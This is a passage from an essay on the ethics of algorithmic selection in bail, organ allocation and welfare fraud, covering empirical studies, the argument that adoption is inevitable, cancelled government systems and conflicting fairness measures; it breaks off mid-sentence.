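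A tool that predicts offending better than people do is not necessarily very accurate. A common measure of accuracy is the AUC, the chance that a tool gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen person who goes on to offend than to one who does not. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect tool has an AUC of 1. A review of six American pretrial tools, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi summarise, found values from 0.64 to 0.73. An AUC of 0.70 means that in three out of ten such pairs, the tool gives the higher score to the person who does not offend. Researchers prefer the AUC to the share of correct predictions because offending can be rare. If only 5% of defendants offend, a tool that predicts nobody will offend is right 95% of the time but identifies none of those who do.

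### Judges and bail in New York

The best-known evidence that an algorithm could outdo professionals comes from *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018). The researchers trained a model to predict what New York City defendants would do if released before trial, mainly whether they would miss their court date, and compared its choices with the judges'.

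Comparing an algorithm's decisions with a judge's is hard because courts learn whether defendants come back only if the judge releases them. If the algorithm would have released someone the judge jailed, the data cannot show whether it was right. Nor can we safely assume that jailed defendants would have behaved like released ones with the same record, because judges may have jailed them for something they saw in the courtroom that made them more dangerous than they looked on paper.

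The researchers compared lenient and strict judges who had been randomly assigned cases. Suppose two judges each receive 100 defendants, and random assignment makes the two groups alike. The lenient judge releases 90, of whom 18 miss their court date. The strict judge releases 80, of whom 14 do. The algorithm starts with the lenient judge's 90, whose behaviour is on record, and jails the 10 it ranks as riskiest. If 7 of those 10 were among the people who missed court, then 11 of the 80 still free missed court, compared with 14 of the strict judge's 80. Both approaches jail 20 people, and the comparison doesn't require guessing how a jailed person would have behaved.

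This method works only for testing the effect of jailing more people than a lenient judge did. To estimate the effect of letting the algorithm make every decision, Kleinberg and colleagues also had to simulate releasing people whom judges had jailed, and to try different assumptions about what the judges might have seen. In one simulation, the algorithm could either cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people or cut the number jailed by up to 41.9% without increasing crime, though a city could not have both gains in full. The researchers also checked whether judges might have been pursuing other aims, such as preventing violence or avoiding racial inequality. In their results, every category of crime fell, including violent crime, and the algorithm could achieve its gains while reducing racial disparities.

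According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, judges gave too much weight to the current charge. They tended to release high-risk people who faced a minor charge and to treat low-risk people with a serious charge as dangerous. The extra people whom strict judges jailed came from the whole range of predicted risk. If these judges had merely tolerated less risk, they would have jailed the next riskiest people instead. Even a model trained to copy the judges' decisions, rather than to predict crime, did better than the judges, presumably because it kept what their decisions had in common and left out the random variation. A hospital that trained a model on its committee's past choices might gain in the same way.

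A later analysis of the same New York data supports a narrower conclusion. Rambachan (2024) estimated that at least 20% of the judges made systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. Replacing human decisions with the algorithm's was an improvement where such mistakes occurred. Whether replacing all of the decisions was an improvement depended on how heavily a policymaker weighed each kind of error.

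### A randomised test in Wisconsin

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reported a less favourable result with a simpler tool. The experiment took place in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge decides soon after an arrest whether to release someone on a signed promise to return or to demand a cash deposit. Some people pay the deposit and go free, so a demand for cash is not the same as jail. The tool, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), calculates risk scores from age and nine factors about criminal history. Another formula turns the scores into a recommendation for or against cash bail, given how much risk the county will tolerate.

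The researchers analysed 1,891 first-arrest cases. The judge saw the PSA's recommendation in about half of them, chosen at random, and decided without it in the rest. Showing the recommendation did not significantly change the error rate, but this result bears more on human oversight than on whether algorithms select better than people. For that question, the important comparison is between the judge's unaided decisions and those the PSA would have made alone.

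No defendant's case was decided by the PSA alone, so the researchers had to work out what the data could still show about such decisions. In 943 hearings where the judge did not have the PSA's recommendation, the judge's decision differed from it 284 times. In 195 of these, the judge released the person on a signature when the PSA's recommendation was cash bail, and in the other 89 the reverse happened.

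The 195 people were released on their signatures, so the court knows how they behaved. The PSA would have needlessly imposed cash bail on everyone among them who stayed out of trouble. Nobody knows how the 89 would have behaved if released on a signature alone, but even if all of them had stayed out of trouble, the PSA would have spared only 89 people needless cash bail. It therefore makes more of these errors than the judge if more than 89 of the 195 stayed out of trouble. There is little doubt that they did, because across the whole study only 18% of people missed court, 25% faced new criminal allegations and 5% faced violent ones.

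Ben-Michael and colleagues use a more refined version of this reasoning and confirm that the PSA alone would have led to substantially more unnecessary cash bail. It was not significantly better at identifying people who would go on to cause trouble. Whether it was worse overall depends on how bad unnecessary cash bail is compared with a wrongful release. When only missed court dates were counted, the judge was clearly preferable if unnecessary bail was at least 1.63 times as bad as a wrongful release. For violent crime, the threshold was only 0.35 times. Below those thresholds the data were inconclusive, and the researchers found no value at which the PSA was clearly preferable. They used interim data from about 40% of the cases in the trial and present the results as an illustration of their method, not as the trial's final results.

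### Why both results can be true

The New York model and the PSA have the same purpose but little else in common. Kleinberg and colleagues trained theirs on New York data, using a method that builds hundreds of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. The PSA adds up a few points, with weights rounded to whole numbers so that staff can calculate the score easily. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi warn that results of this kind may reflect the particular tool more than algorithms in general.

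An algorithm's results depend on its cutoff as well as its forecasts. In the Wisconsin hearings without a recommendation, the judge demanded cash in about 25% of cases, while following the PSA would have meant demanding it in about 36%. A stricter rule will demand cash needlessly from more people, even if it ranks them well. In the New York simulations, the algorithm could jail no more people than the judges did, so it could not do worse just by being harsher. If Dane County had set a higher bar for recommending cash bail, following the PSA would have led to fewer needless demands for cash, but also to the release of more people who then missed court. Part of the PSA's poor result may therefore come from the county's choice of cutoff rather than the forecasts.

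People also vary in how well they decide. New York's figures cover many judges, some of whom made systematic mistakes, and a court in Wisconsin may have done better. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* that 90% of the judges they studied did worse than an algorithm when they overrode it. The others may have noticed something it missed. An institution with careful decision-makers has less to gain from a formula than one with careless ones, so a result from one city is weak evidence about what an institution in another would gain.

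The New York result also relies more heavily on assumptions. Defendants came before lenient judges by chance, but the largest gains come from simulating decisions that nobody made. In Wisconsin, the researchers randomised the assignment themselves and needed fewer assumptions, but they could only narrow the answer for the PSA alone to a range. Neither study had an algorithm make the decisions about real defendants. The 24.7% figure therefore estimates what a good model might achieve under favourable conditions, and a risk score that an official buys will probably fall short of it.

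Both tools belong to an older generation, but newer ones may not forecast much better from the same information. Machine learning helps most with rich material such as text, images and sound, while a typical risk tool uses only a few facts about each person. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report mixed evidence on whether machine learning predicts crime any better than older statistical methods, which most risk tools in use still rely on. If newer systems do much better, it will more likely be because they can read the case file, which gives them some of the information that only the judge had before.

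### Language models

A language model that can read a case file may still choose badly. Ben-Michael and colleagues also gave Llama 3, an open model from 2024, the same facts that the PSA used and asked it to decide on bail as a Dane County judge would. It was harsher than the real judge, and would have imposed far more needless cash bail and made more errors overall.

The test was hard because the model hadn't been trained on what happened to earlier defendants and lacked the fuller information available to the judge. But the task itself was simple, requiring only a yes or no based on a dozen facts. Much stronger models released since then might do better, especially if they had the whole file or could learn from records of past outcomes. Llama 3's poor result is mostly a reason not to assume that a model can set bail just because it writes fluently about it.

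When a question is about values, researchers can compare a model's choices with people's but have no record of right answers to check them against. Dickerson and colleagues found that language models gave far more uniform answers than people do about who should get a kidney. In a 2025 study of moral dilemmas, Cheung and colleagues found that models had some human biases in a stronger form. The models were more likely than people to favour doing nothing over acting. Most also tended to answer "no", which could reverse their advice when the researchers reworded the question.

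The second bias would be serious in a hospital. A model might output "no" both when asked whether Ben should receive the kidney and when asked whether the hospital should refuse him. People are inconsistent too, but a committee member who gave both answers in one meeting would probably notice. The model's bias affects every case that staff phrase in the same way, so it would not average out over many patients as the effect of one doctor's bad mood might. A hospital could easily detect the bias by asking the model each question in both forms, which is harder to do with committee members who remember their first answer.

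### Better predictions and better decisions

Many critics would object even to a model that forecast perfectly, because courts and hospitals do not exist to predict missed hearings or survival. In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) direct this criticism at the use of machine learning to predict individuals' futures and make decisions about them accordingly. After reviewing 387 reports, articles and other documents, they argue that the practice fails on its own terms, because recurring flaws that better technology can rarely fix cancel the accuracy, fairness and efficiency developers claim for it. They conclude that people should treat any such system as illegitimate by default until its developer shows how it avoids these flaws.

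Part of the difficulty is that predicting what will happen differs from knowing what to do about it. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) observe that designers build many automated decision systems to solve prediction problems, but a hospital needs to know what difference a kidney would make. Imagine a third patient, Cara, who would live 20 years with a transplant and 13 without one. Ben would live 10 years with a transplant and 2 without. A model that accurately predicted survival after the operation would rank Cara far above Ben, though she would gain 7 years and he would gain 8. The hospital can avoid this mistake by estimating the gain instead, but its records would have the same gap that the New York researchers faced, because nobody sees how long a transplant patient would have lived without the new kidney.

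The same is true of bail. A defendant may be likely to miss court because he has no car or forgets dates, and a lift or a reminder might help him more than jail. A forecast of what he will do if released on the usual terms doesn't account for those options. The outcome being predicted may also be a poor choice. Courts often measure reoffending by new arrests, which depend partly on where the police patrol, so a model can get better at predicting arrests without getting better at predicting crime.

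Even a good forecast of the right outcome may leave a trade-off. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), also discussed by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, studied a risk tool that Virginia introduced for sentencing. They estimated, more tentatively than the New York researchers, that always following the tool's advice would have led to shorter sentences, fewer people in prison and slightly more reoffending. The legislature wanted fewer low-risk people in prison, so it might call that a success. Someone who gave more weight to the additional victims might not, and making the tool more accurate would not settle their disagreement.

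Defenders of algorithms can reply that people also decide by prediction. A judge who jails a defendant because he might flee has made a forecast, just as Ben's doctors did, and may have chosen a poor target for it without saying what the target was. If prediction about individuals is suspect in itself, so are these human decisions, and refusing to use an algorithm does not remove the problem. With a written model, critics can at least find the target and object to it.

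This reply is convincing against anyone who treats prediction as a fault peculiar to machines, but less so against the demand that developers justify their systems. A judge considering the risk of flight can also think of sending a reminder, or see that the charge is flimsy. A system that turns a score directly into a decision can't do either unless someone designed it to. Kleinberg and colleagues say that getting value from machine learning requires clarity about how predictions connect to decisions. Developers could offer the kind of evidence found in their study, by comparing a system with the people who now decide, on the same cases, and checking the other things those people might care about.

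Wang and colleagues' default would be fairer if it applied to human procedures too. A hospital would have to show that a formula forecasts better than its committee before replacing the committee, and if it wanted to keep using the committee's forecasts, it would have to compare them with what later happened to the patients. It could do this with the records it already has.

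## If algorithms will be adopted anyway, is the real choice which algorithm?

Wang and colleagues want developers to justify a predictive system before anyone relies on it. That demand achieves little if hospitals, courts and welfare offices will install the systems regardless. Some people who care about the ethics of algorithms expect this, and conclude that they should work on improving the systems. Someone can accept this reasoning, the adoption argument, and still object to automated selection. An ethicist could agree with Susienka that Ben deserves a human decision, expect the hospital to use a formula anyway, and work on improving the formula.

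### The argument and its defenders

The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Institutions will use algorithms for high-stakes selection whatever ethicists say.
2. The algorithms they could use differ in ethical quality.
3. Ethicists who help can change which algorithm an institution uses.
4. Their help does not make adoption so much more likely that the extra harm cancels the gain.
5. So ethicists should help institutions to use the better algorithm.

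*Automating ethics*, an essay from the technology publisher O'Reilly, notes that systems already approve loans and recommend jail sentences, and argues that claiming only to follow the data is itself an ethical stance. There are too many such decisions for people to make them all, so the essay concludes that the only way to do better is to build ethics into the systems. Its writer finds this position "problematic and troubling" but sees no alternative.

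The essay's model is Gmail's spam filter, which works in the background, passes doubtful messages to the user and keeps rejected ones for 30 days in case it was wrong. The writer also wants people to be able to override machines and get redress from a human. But the argument that there are too many decisions for people to make is much more convincing for spam than for kidneys. Nobody could sort the world's email by hand, while a committee can discuss Ada and Ben. A kidney given to Ada also can't be taken back after 30 days.

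Drezga-Kleiminger and colleagues make a more modest version of this argument. They observe that formulas already largely determine who gets a liver, so moving to a more complex AI with programmed objectives might be only a small step. They don't say that hospitals should take it. Sarah Davidson, chief executive of the foundation Carnegie UK, reasons similarly about public services in her foreword to *Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022). She expects governments to start more automated projects and therefore asks for stronger safeguards.

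Institutions that ignore ethicists on whether to use an algorithm may still listen to them on which one to use, probably because that advice can be cheaper to follow. A hospital that has already bought a ranking system needs only an afternoon to change the weight on waiting time. It will probably be less willing to hire staff to hear appeals, because that is expensive. Ethicists may therefore be able to change an algorithm only in the ways that matter least to the institution.

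### The break-even point

A made-up example shows how much depends on each premise. Harm is measured relative to human-only decisions, which score 0. A bad algorithm scores 10 and a good one 4. If an ethicist helps and the hospital adopts an algorithm, there is a 50% chance that it is the good one, so the expected harm of adoption is 7. If her help also makes adoption 95% likely, the expected harm of helping is 0.95 × 7 = 6.65.

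If she refuses, the hospital will use the bad algorithm or none. If the hospital is 80% likely to adopt the bad algorithm without her, refusing has an expected harm of 8, and helping is better. If the likelihood is only 50%, the expected harm of refusing falls to 5, and refusing is better.

More generally, let q be the chance of adoption if she helps, p the chance if she refuses, and s the chance that her help secures the good algorithm. Let B and G be the harms of the bad and good algorithms. Then

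harm if she helps = q × (s × G + (1 − s) × B)

harm if she refuses = p × B

In the example, the two options are equally good when p is 66.5%, and refusing is better when p is lower. The table keeps B at 10 and q at 95% and varies the other two numbers.

| Harm of the good algorithm | Chance that help secures it | Expected harm if she helps | Refusing is better if adoption without her is below |
|---|---|---|---|
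| 4 | 10% | 8.93 | 89.3% |
| 4 | 50% | 6.65 | 66.5% |
| 4 | 90% | 4.37 | 43.7% |
| −4 | 50% | 2.85 | 28.5% |
| −4 | 80% | −1.14 | Never |

In the top row, the hospital consults the ethicist when the design is nearly finished and rarely takes her advice, so helping makes sense only if adoption is close to certain. The last two rows describe a good algorithm that does less harm than people's own decisions, as Kleinberg and colleagues' simulations suggest a bail algorithm might. If her chance of securing such an algorithm is above about 71%, she should help even if her refusal would certainly stop the project. The case for helping then doesn't depend on adoption being inevitable, because the algorithm is worth having anyway.

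The calculation can include the wrong that Susienka describes. Suppose that leaving the choice to any algorithm adds 3 units of harm, because doing so fails to respect the people being ranked. The bad algorithm then scores 13 and the good one 7, and refusing is better whenever the chance of adoption without help is below about 73%, instead of 66.5%. So the objection makes refusing better in more cases, but not in all of them. Someone who thinks that no benefit could make up for the wrong will reject the whole method.

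In practice, an ethicist's chances of changing the algorithm and of stopping it also tend to rise and fall together. She has a good chance of doing either if the hospital needs her signature to get its board's approval, but can probably do neither if the hospital doesn't need her. The adoption argument works best between these cases, where an institution is determined to go ahead but has no strong views about the design.

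### "If I don't, someone else will"

People have long excused taking part in something bad by saying it would happen anyway. In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons. A laboratory that develops them offers him a job. If he refuses, it will hire a keener chemist who will push the research further. If George only adds up the harms, he should accept. Williams thought that deciding this way treats George's deepest commitments as just one more item to add up.

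The ethicist at the hospital is in a similar position to George, who limits the harm by working less eagerly than his rival would. But she limits it by doing her job well, which makes the algorithm better and therefore easier to sell.

Jonathan Glover examined this excuse in 1975. In his example, 100 bandits raid a village where 100 people each have a bowl of 100 beans. A bandit who eats a whole bowl has plainly robbed somebody. If every bandit instead takes one bean from every bowl, the villagers go just as hungry, but none of them would notice the difference any one bandit made. Glover concluded that people should count their share of a harm even when it is too small to notice. Endorsements of algorithms may add up in the same way. One professor's name on an advisory board probably wouldn't change any hospital's decision, but hundreds of names could make algorithmic selection look like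 accepted practice.

Some decisions are all-or-nothing. If the hospital will go ahead with the project unless nearly every ethicist boycotts it, one ethicist's refusal may achieve nothing. But her help may also achieve nothing if another ethicist would have taken the post and given the same advice. To conclude that she ought to help, she has to believe that she is hard to replace but everyone else on the project is easy to replace.

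A refusal by the whole profession could also reduce the harm more than hers alone. If nobody else is willing to help and her lone refusal would leave adoption at 94%, the expected harm from refusing is 9.4, clearly worse than the 6.65 from helping. But a public refusal by the whole profession might lower adoption to 50% and the expected harm to 5. She therefore has a reason to find out, before she accepts the post, whether her colleagues would refuse together.

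### Planning around bad choices

According to the adoption argument, people should choose in light of what others will do, even if those others ought to do something else. Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter discussed a similar question in 1986, using the example of Professor Procrastinate. An editor invites him to review a book. He is the best person for the job, and the best outcome would be for him to accept and write the review. But if he accepts, he will never get round to writing it, although nothing prevents him. If he declines, somebody else will write a decent review.

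Jackson and Pargetter argued that he ought to decline, because if he accepted, he would not write the review. Philosophers call this view actualism. Possibilists reply that he ought to accept, since he could accept and then write, and his own laziness is a poor excuse.

Procrastinate is predicting his own behaviour, while the ethicist is predicting the behaviour of a hospital whose decision she cannot make. Possibilists object when people use their own future failings as an excuse, but she is not doing that. Both sides can therefore let her plan around a bad choice that she cannot prevent.

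The argument that algorithms are coming anyway is weaker when the hospital's director makes it, because she decides whether her hospital uses one. Even Jackson and Pargetter thought that Procrastinate ought to accept and write the review, so his prediction that he won't write it doesn't clear him of blame. Likewise, a director who could keep the committee needs a better reason to replace it than a prediction that she will. An employer might have such a reason if its competitors were adopting hiring software and it could not survive without doing the same. The argument is a reasonable guide for outsiders with little power, but when the people who decide on adoption use it, they treat their own choice as something outside their control.

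The puzzle can also apply to the ethicist's later conduct. She may join the project intending to resign if the hospital chooses the bad algorithm. But if she knows she will probably stay once she has a salary and colleagues she likes, an actualist would tell her to take that into account before joining.

### Lending respectability

Helping to improve an algorithm may make a bad practice look acceptable. *A Mulching Proposal* (Keyes, Durbin and Hutson, 2019) makes this objection through satire, in the form of a technical audit of Logan-Nolan Industries, an invented company that turns old people into food. The company's algorithm finds people over 60 with few social ties, and drones collect them. The auditors find that it selects 44.6% of the white cisgender men in their test data but only 1.1% of the white non-binary people. After the company gathers more data, the algorithm selects between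 41.2% and 56.9% of every group. The company also gives each victim ten seconds to dispute the classification and lets relatives appeal within 30 days of the death.

The algorithm becomes fairer between groups by killing a larger share of every group except white cisgender men. An ethicist who judged it only by differences between groups would call this progress. Keyes and colleagues have imaginary critics accuse the auditors of legitimising the company and accepting an inhumane system as inevitable. *Slurry-as-a-Service* (2026) updates the satire with a language model that can be steered towards any society's values when it selects victims.

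The satire is a strong argument against the view that an audit can justify any task. But it doesn't show that algorithms are the problem. A committee of kind and thoughtful people choosing whom to mulch would be just as monstrous, and Keyes and colleagues' critics oppose mulching whoever does the choosing. Nobody has to be mulched, whereas a hospital that abandons its formula for allocating a kidney still has to choose between Ada and Ben. A welfare office that abandons a system for picking out suspected fraudsters could investigate fewer people, so the objection is much stronger against its system than against the hospital's.

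Powles and Nissenbaum, in *The Seductive Diversion of ‘Solving’ Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, made a related argument in 2018 without the satire. They think that talk of bias and talk of inevitability support each other. A company that admits its system is biased appears honest and makes bias seem like one of the side effects of progress, to be reduced over time. Each improvement then counts as a victory, even if it only changes which people the system harms. Meanwhile, nobody asks whether the company should build the system at all. According to cApStAn's summary of their article, *Is solving bias in artificial intelligence distracting us from the real issues*, they also want accountability mechanisms outside the companies and insist that society must always be able to stop using automated systems that do it too much harm.

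Work on bias can also give people a reason to stop a system. Chappidi and Singh (2026), in *To Build or Not to Build?*, examined 91 abandoned AI systems and found concerns about bias or discrimination in 41 of them. Some of the evidence behind such concerns comes from the kind of measurement that Powles and Nissenbaum consider a diversion. Whether measurement leads people to repair a system or cancel it depends partly on who does the measuring and whether they may publish the results. An ethicist who doesn't want to lend her name to a bad project could insist, before she starts, on the right to publish and to recommend that the hospital drop the algorithm.

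The worry that calling adoption inevitable helps bring it about is also plausible. An official who hears that every other city is buying a system may buy one to avoid falling behind. Van Voorst (2025) writes in *Redefining intelligence* that governments worldwide present AI as inevitable for the future of healthcare. Chappidi and Singh cite interviews with American public agencies in which pressure from outside organisations critically influenced decisions about AI tools. Such pressure could push an agency towards or away from adoption, so the interviews only partly support the worry.

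*The Managerial Effects of Algorithmic Fairness Activism* (Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and Matz, 2020) provides better evidence that arguments affect adoption. It reports two experiments, each with about 500 American adults who had management experience. Participants read about companies deciding whether to use an algorithm for hiring or lending, and recommended for or against it. In one experiment, some participants first read an article arguing that bias in AI is unavoidable. Their support for using the algorithm fell by 0.28 standard deviations, roughly enough to move an average participant from the 50th percentile to the 39th. Others read an article arguing that algorithms may be less biased than the people they replace, and their support rose by 0.19 standard deviations.

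These are modest effects on decisions about imaginary companies, but they count against the premise that adoption will happen whatever ethicists say. They also support the fear that a favourable comparison with human decision-makers makes adoption more likely. However, in the cases that participants read, the algorithm treated men and women, or racial groups, more equally than the existing process did. By discouraging adoption, the article about unavoidable bias pushed managers towards the less equal option. It also made them less likely to take the existing process into account, even when they could look it up with one click.

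The other experiment tested whether looking scientific makes an argument more persuasive. Participants read an expert's report for or against an algorithm. Some got a version that repeated the same points in mathematical notation and was attributed to a physicist instead of a sociologist. This strengthened the effect of a favourable report by 0.27 standard deviations and of an unfavourable one by 0.21. So managers do seem to be swayed by scientific presentation, but ethicists can also use it to argue against an algorithm.

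### How often institutions turn back

Whether adoption is inevitable depends on the institution and the task. In liver transplantation, formulas already rank the patients. American courts use several risk tools, but judges can still ignore them. It is harder to find out how many welfare offices and police forces use such systems, because governments often don't tell the public. When Redden and colleagues looked for systems that governments had cancelled, there were no official registers, so they asked experts and searched news reports and official documents.

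Research carried out mostly in 2020 found 61 algorithmic systems that governments in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had paused or cancelled. Of these, 32 were in policing and law, 12 were for detecting welfare fraud and only one was in health. Institutions stopped 31 after putting them into use, 9 after a pilot and 3 during development. The other 18 were bans or moratoriums imposed in advance. Many of those concerned facial recognition, which mostly identifies people instead of ranking them, so they are less relevant to high-stakes selection.

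Several of the systems involved important decisions about people. New Zealand decided against a model for identifying children at risk of abuse. In 2015, after two years, Michigan stopped using a system called MiDAS to assess unemployment claims for fraud. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which pursued people for supposed overpayments of benefits, lasted from 2016 to 2019. In 2020 the police in Durham, England, stopped using a tool for predicting reoffending, and the Netherlands ended a welfare-fraud system called SyRI. More recently, Amsterdam abandoned a welfare model that it had tried hard to make fair.

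Stopping a system after people have used it is a poor substitute for never starting, because by then it may have affected thousands of people. Half of the 61 cases were stopped after use, and in more than half of those, a government review or a legal challenge contributed to the decision. An ethicist who refuses to help because she expects the public to stop the system later should count the harm done in the meantime.

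Chappidi and Singh's cases are more recent, running from 2016 to 2025, and cover companies as well as governments. They searched a public database of AI incidents and controversies and found 91 abandoned systems, 77 of which were already in use. Ethical concerns contributed to 81 of the decisions to abandon a system, complaints and criticism from outside or inside the organisation to 48, and legal concerns to 38. The 91 cases made up less than 5% of the database's 2,109 entries, but that isn't the share of all AI systems that institutions abandon, because the database contains only systems that attracted attention and omits projects dropped quietly at an early stage.

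To find some of these quieter decisions, Chappidi and Singh also surveyed 28 people who work on AI. Respondents described 12 abandoned projects, most of them stopped before anyone used them, and 5 that had gone ahead although the respondent thought they shouldn't have. Projects were usually stopped because they ran into technical trouble, cost too much or lost managers' support, which had little to do with ethics. The survey is far too small to give reliable rates, but it suggests that adoption can fail for many ordinary reasons. Chappidi and Singh also cite a report that only 16% of AI projects of all kinds had spread across a whole company.

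In Redden and colleagues' study, too, the most common reason for cancelling a system was officials' doubt about whether it worked, which contributed to 31 of the 61 decisions. Criticism or protest from civil society contributed to 26, investigative journalism to 24 and legal action to 19. An ethicist who thinks a system is wrong can therefore do more than help design it or stay away. She could test its forecasts, advise the people suing over it or explain it to a journalist. The break-even calculation leaves out these options, which could lower the chance of adoption more than a silent refusal would.

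*The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024) describes abandoning an algorithm as a decision made "from above", usually after others have called for it. People affected by these systems often cannot opt out individually, so they have to persuade the institution. Ben can't opt out of the hospital's ranking and still get a kidney, but the hospital may drop the formula if patients, doctors and journalists all object.

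None of this supports the claim that institutions will always use algorithms whatever anyone says. Many institutions will plainly use some algorithm, but that doesn't tell an ethicist what a particular hospital will do about a particular system. She needs to estimate how likely the system is to be used even if she refuses to help. For liver allocation, where no transplant unit is likely to abandon scoring, the estimate should be high, and helping to improve the formula makes sense. For a new welfare-fraud model that has not passed a pilot, the record of cancellations gives her good reason to doubt that refusing would be futile.

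### What the public will accept

Public opinion affects both how likely adoption is and how much good an algorithm can do. In *Consumers Object to Algorithms Making Morally Relevant Tradeoffs*, Dietvorst and Bartels concluded that people resist algorithms partly because of how they expect algorithms to decide. They suspected that people see algorithms as maximisers, which choose whatever should produce the most of some measured outcome. For example, a maximising algorithm might give each kidney to whoever would gain the most years of life, however long others had waited.

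Researchers first asked 707 Americans about seven decisions that a health insurer makes. For every decision, participants expected an algorithm to maximise more than a human employee would. A second group of 706 imagined being customers of an insurer that was considering replacing an employee with an algorithm. On a scale from 1 (would not switch insurers) to 5 (would switch), the average was 1.81 if the algorithm chose who received advertisements and 3.38 if it decided whether to cover a prescribed medicine. The more participants saw a decision as a moral one, the more likely they were to say they would switch. In two further studies, participants preferred a human more strongly for decisions they saw as moral, even though the researchers had told them that both performed equally well.

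The last study, with 1,605 participants, tested the effect of maximising separately from the effect of using an algorithm. When a new employee decided on medicines, the average intention to switch was 2.10. It rose to 2.66 when the insurer trained that employee to weigh only measurable costs and benefits. With an algorithm, it was 2.91 when such training was not mentioned and 3.08 when it was. Teaching a person to maximise raised the intention to switch by more than two thirds as much as replacing the person with an algorithm did. A hospital that told its committee to consider only years gained might face some of the same anger as one that installed a formula. Giving weight to Ben's six-year wait might make the formula more acceptable, though Dietvorst and Bartels doubt that designers could build in all the moral rules people care about.

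Dietvorst's business school, Chicago Booth, reports that he suggests giving a person the final say when a decision clearly has a moral side. An organisation could do this to make better decisions or only to quiet its critics, and Powles and Nissenbaum would presumably suspect the second motive.

Not everyone opposes algorithms in moral decisions. More than two thirds of the people in Drezga-Kleiminger and colleagues' British survey accepted AI in liver allocation. Of all respondents, 82% thought AI would be less biased than people, but 73% thought it less likely to consider the details of each case, and 62% agreed that it would dehumanise healthcare. That last belief was the best predictor of opposition. Asked to divide 100 points among five qualities of a decision-maker, participants gave accuracy the most and empathy the least. Their views on which facts about patients should count were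 almost the same for an AI as for a transplant committee.

The British survey and the American studies measured different things. Dietvorst and Bartels asked customers whether they would leave an insurer, which might be maximising its profits at their expense. A transplant service is trying to save lives with too few livers, and its patients cannot switch to a competitor. Potential donors can still refuse to donate, however. In the liver survey, 72.7% disagreed that they would be less likely to donate if AI allocated the organs, while 10.5% agreed. Drezga-Kleiminger and colleagues caution that some of the 10.5% might not have donated anyway, but note that a real fall of 10% would be serious. An algorithm that got 5% more benefit from each liver would not make up for that fall, because 90% of the livers at 105% of the benefit would give patients only 94.5% of the previous total benefit.

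## What makes one selection algorithm more ethical than another?

According to the adoption argument, ethicists should steer institutions towards the better algorithm, which assumes that someone can tell which one is better. In the break-even example, the bad algorithm had a harm of 10 and the good one a harm of 4, but real algorithms don't come with such numbers. Some comparisons need little moral theory, because one algorithm predicts the wrong thing or disadvantages a group for no benefit. Others require someone to decide how much weight to give different people's claims.

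### Predicting the wrong thing

Many American health systems offer extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments, to patients with complex illnesses. They can't offer it to everyone, so they use commercial algorithms to find the patients who need it most. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used algorithm, using the records of 43,539 white and 6,079 Black patients. The algorithm's target variable was the cost of a patient's care in the coming year. This choice looked harmless because sicker people usually cost more, insurers already record costs, and the algorithm didn't use race.

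Yet Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, the score that automatically put patients forward for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups. But Black patients cost about $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of conditions, perhaps because they had more trouble getting to a doctor, trusted the health system less or received different treatment. An algorithm that predicted their costs correctly would therefore underestimate how ill they were.

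To measure the effect, the researchers simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients among the automatically selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. No real algorithm could be expected to match that, because the simulation used patients' actual illnesses, which an algorithm has to predict. The researchers also trained three new models that differed only in what they were trained to predict, and looked at the patients each ranked in the top 3%.

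| Target variable | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the target nearly doubled the share of Black patients. Doctors helped decide who joined the real programme, but they corrected very little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who joined, compared with the 18.3% expected if the health system had picked at random among patients with similar scores.

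The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. When it and the researchers tested a target that combined health with cost, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

This comparison is easy because the programme exists to help people with complex health needs, and the new targets serve that purpose better. Someone who cared only about money could defend predicting cost, but even they might prefer to predict avoidable cost, because Obermeyer and colleagues note that such programmes save money mainly by preventing emergencies and increase some other kinds of spending.

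A better target won't always remove the problem. Suppose the hospital trains a model to predict how many years Ada and Ben would gain from a transplant, and poorer patients in its records died sooner because they couldn't afford their medicines after the operation. The model would rank the next poor patient lower, and its forecast might be correct. The hospital would then have to decide whether it is right for poverty to count against someone who needs a kidney.

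### Fairness measures that conflict

Even with the right target, an algorithm can be fair by one measure and unfair by another. Suppose a welfare office uses an algorithm to decide whose claims to investigate for fraud. It assesses two groups of 100 people. The share of people who have committed fraud, called the base rate, is 50% in the first group and 20% in the second. (Real rates would be far lower, but round numbers keep the sums simple.) The algorithm finds 60% of the fraudsters in each group, and 60% of the people it flags in each group are fraudsters.

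| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudsters | 50 | 20 |
| Fraudsters flagged | 30 (60%) | 12 (60%) |
| Honest people | 50 | 80 |
| Honest people flagged | 20 (40%) | 8 (10%) |
| Everyone flagged | 50 | 20 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 60% | 60% |

An honest person in the first group is four times as likely to face an investigation as an honest person in the second, and can reasonably call that unfair. The office can correctly answer that flagged people are equally likely to be fraudsters in both groups, and that it is no more lenient towards fraudsters in one than in the other.

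Better programming cannot make every measure equal. If precision is the share of flags that are correct, then

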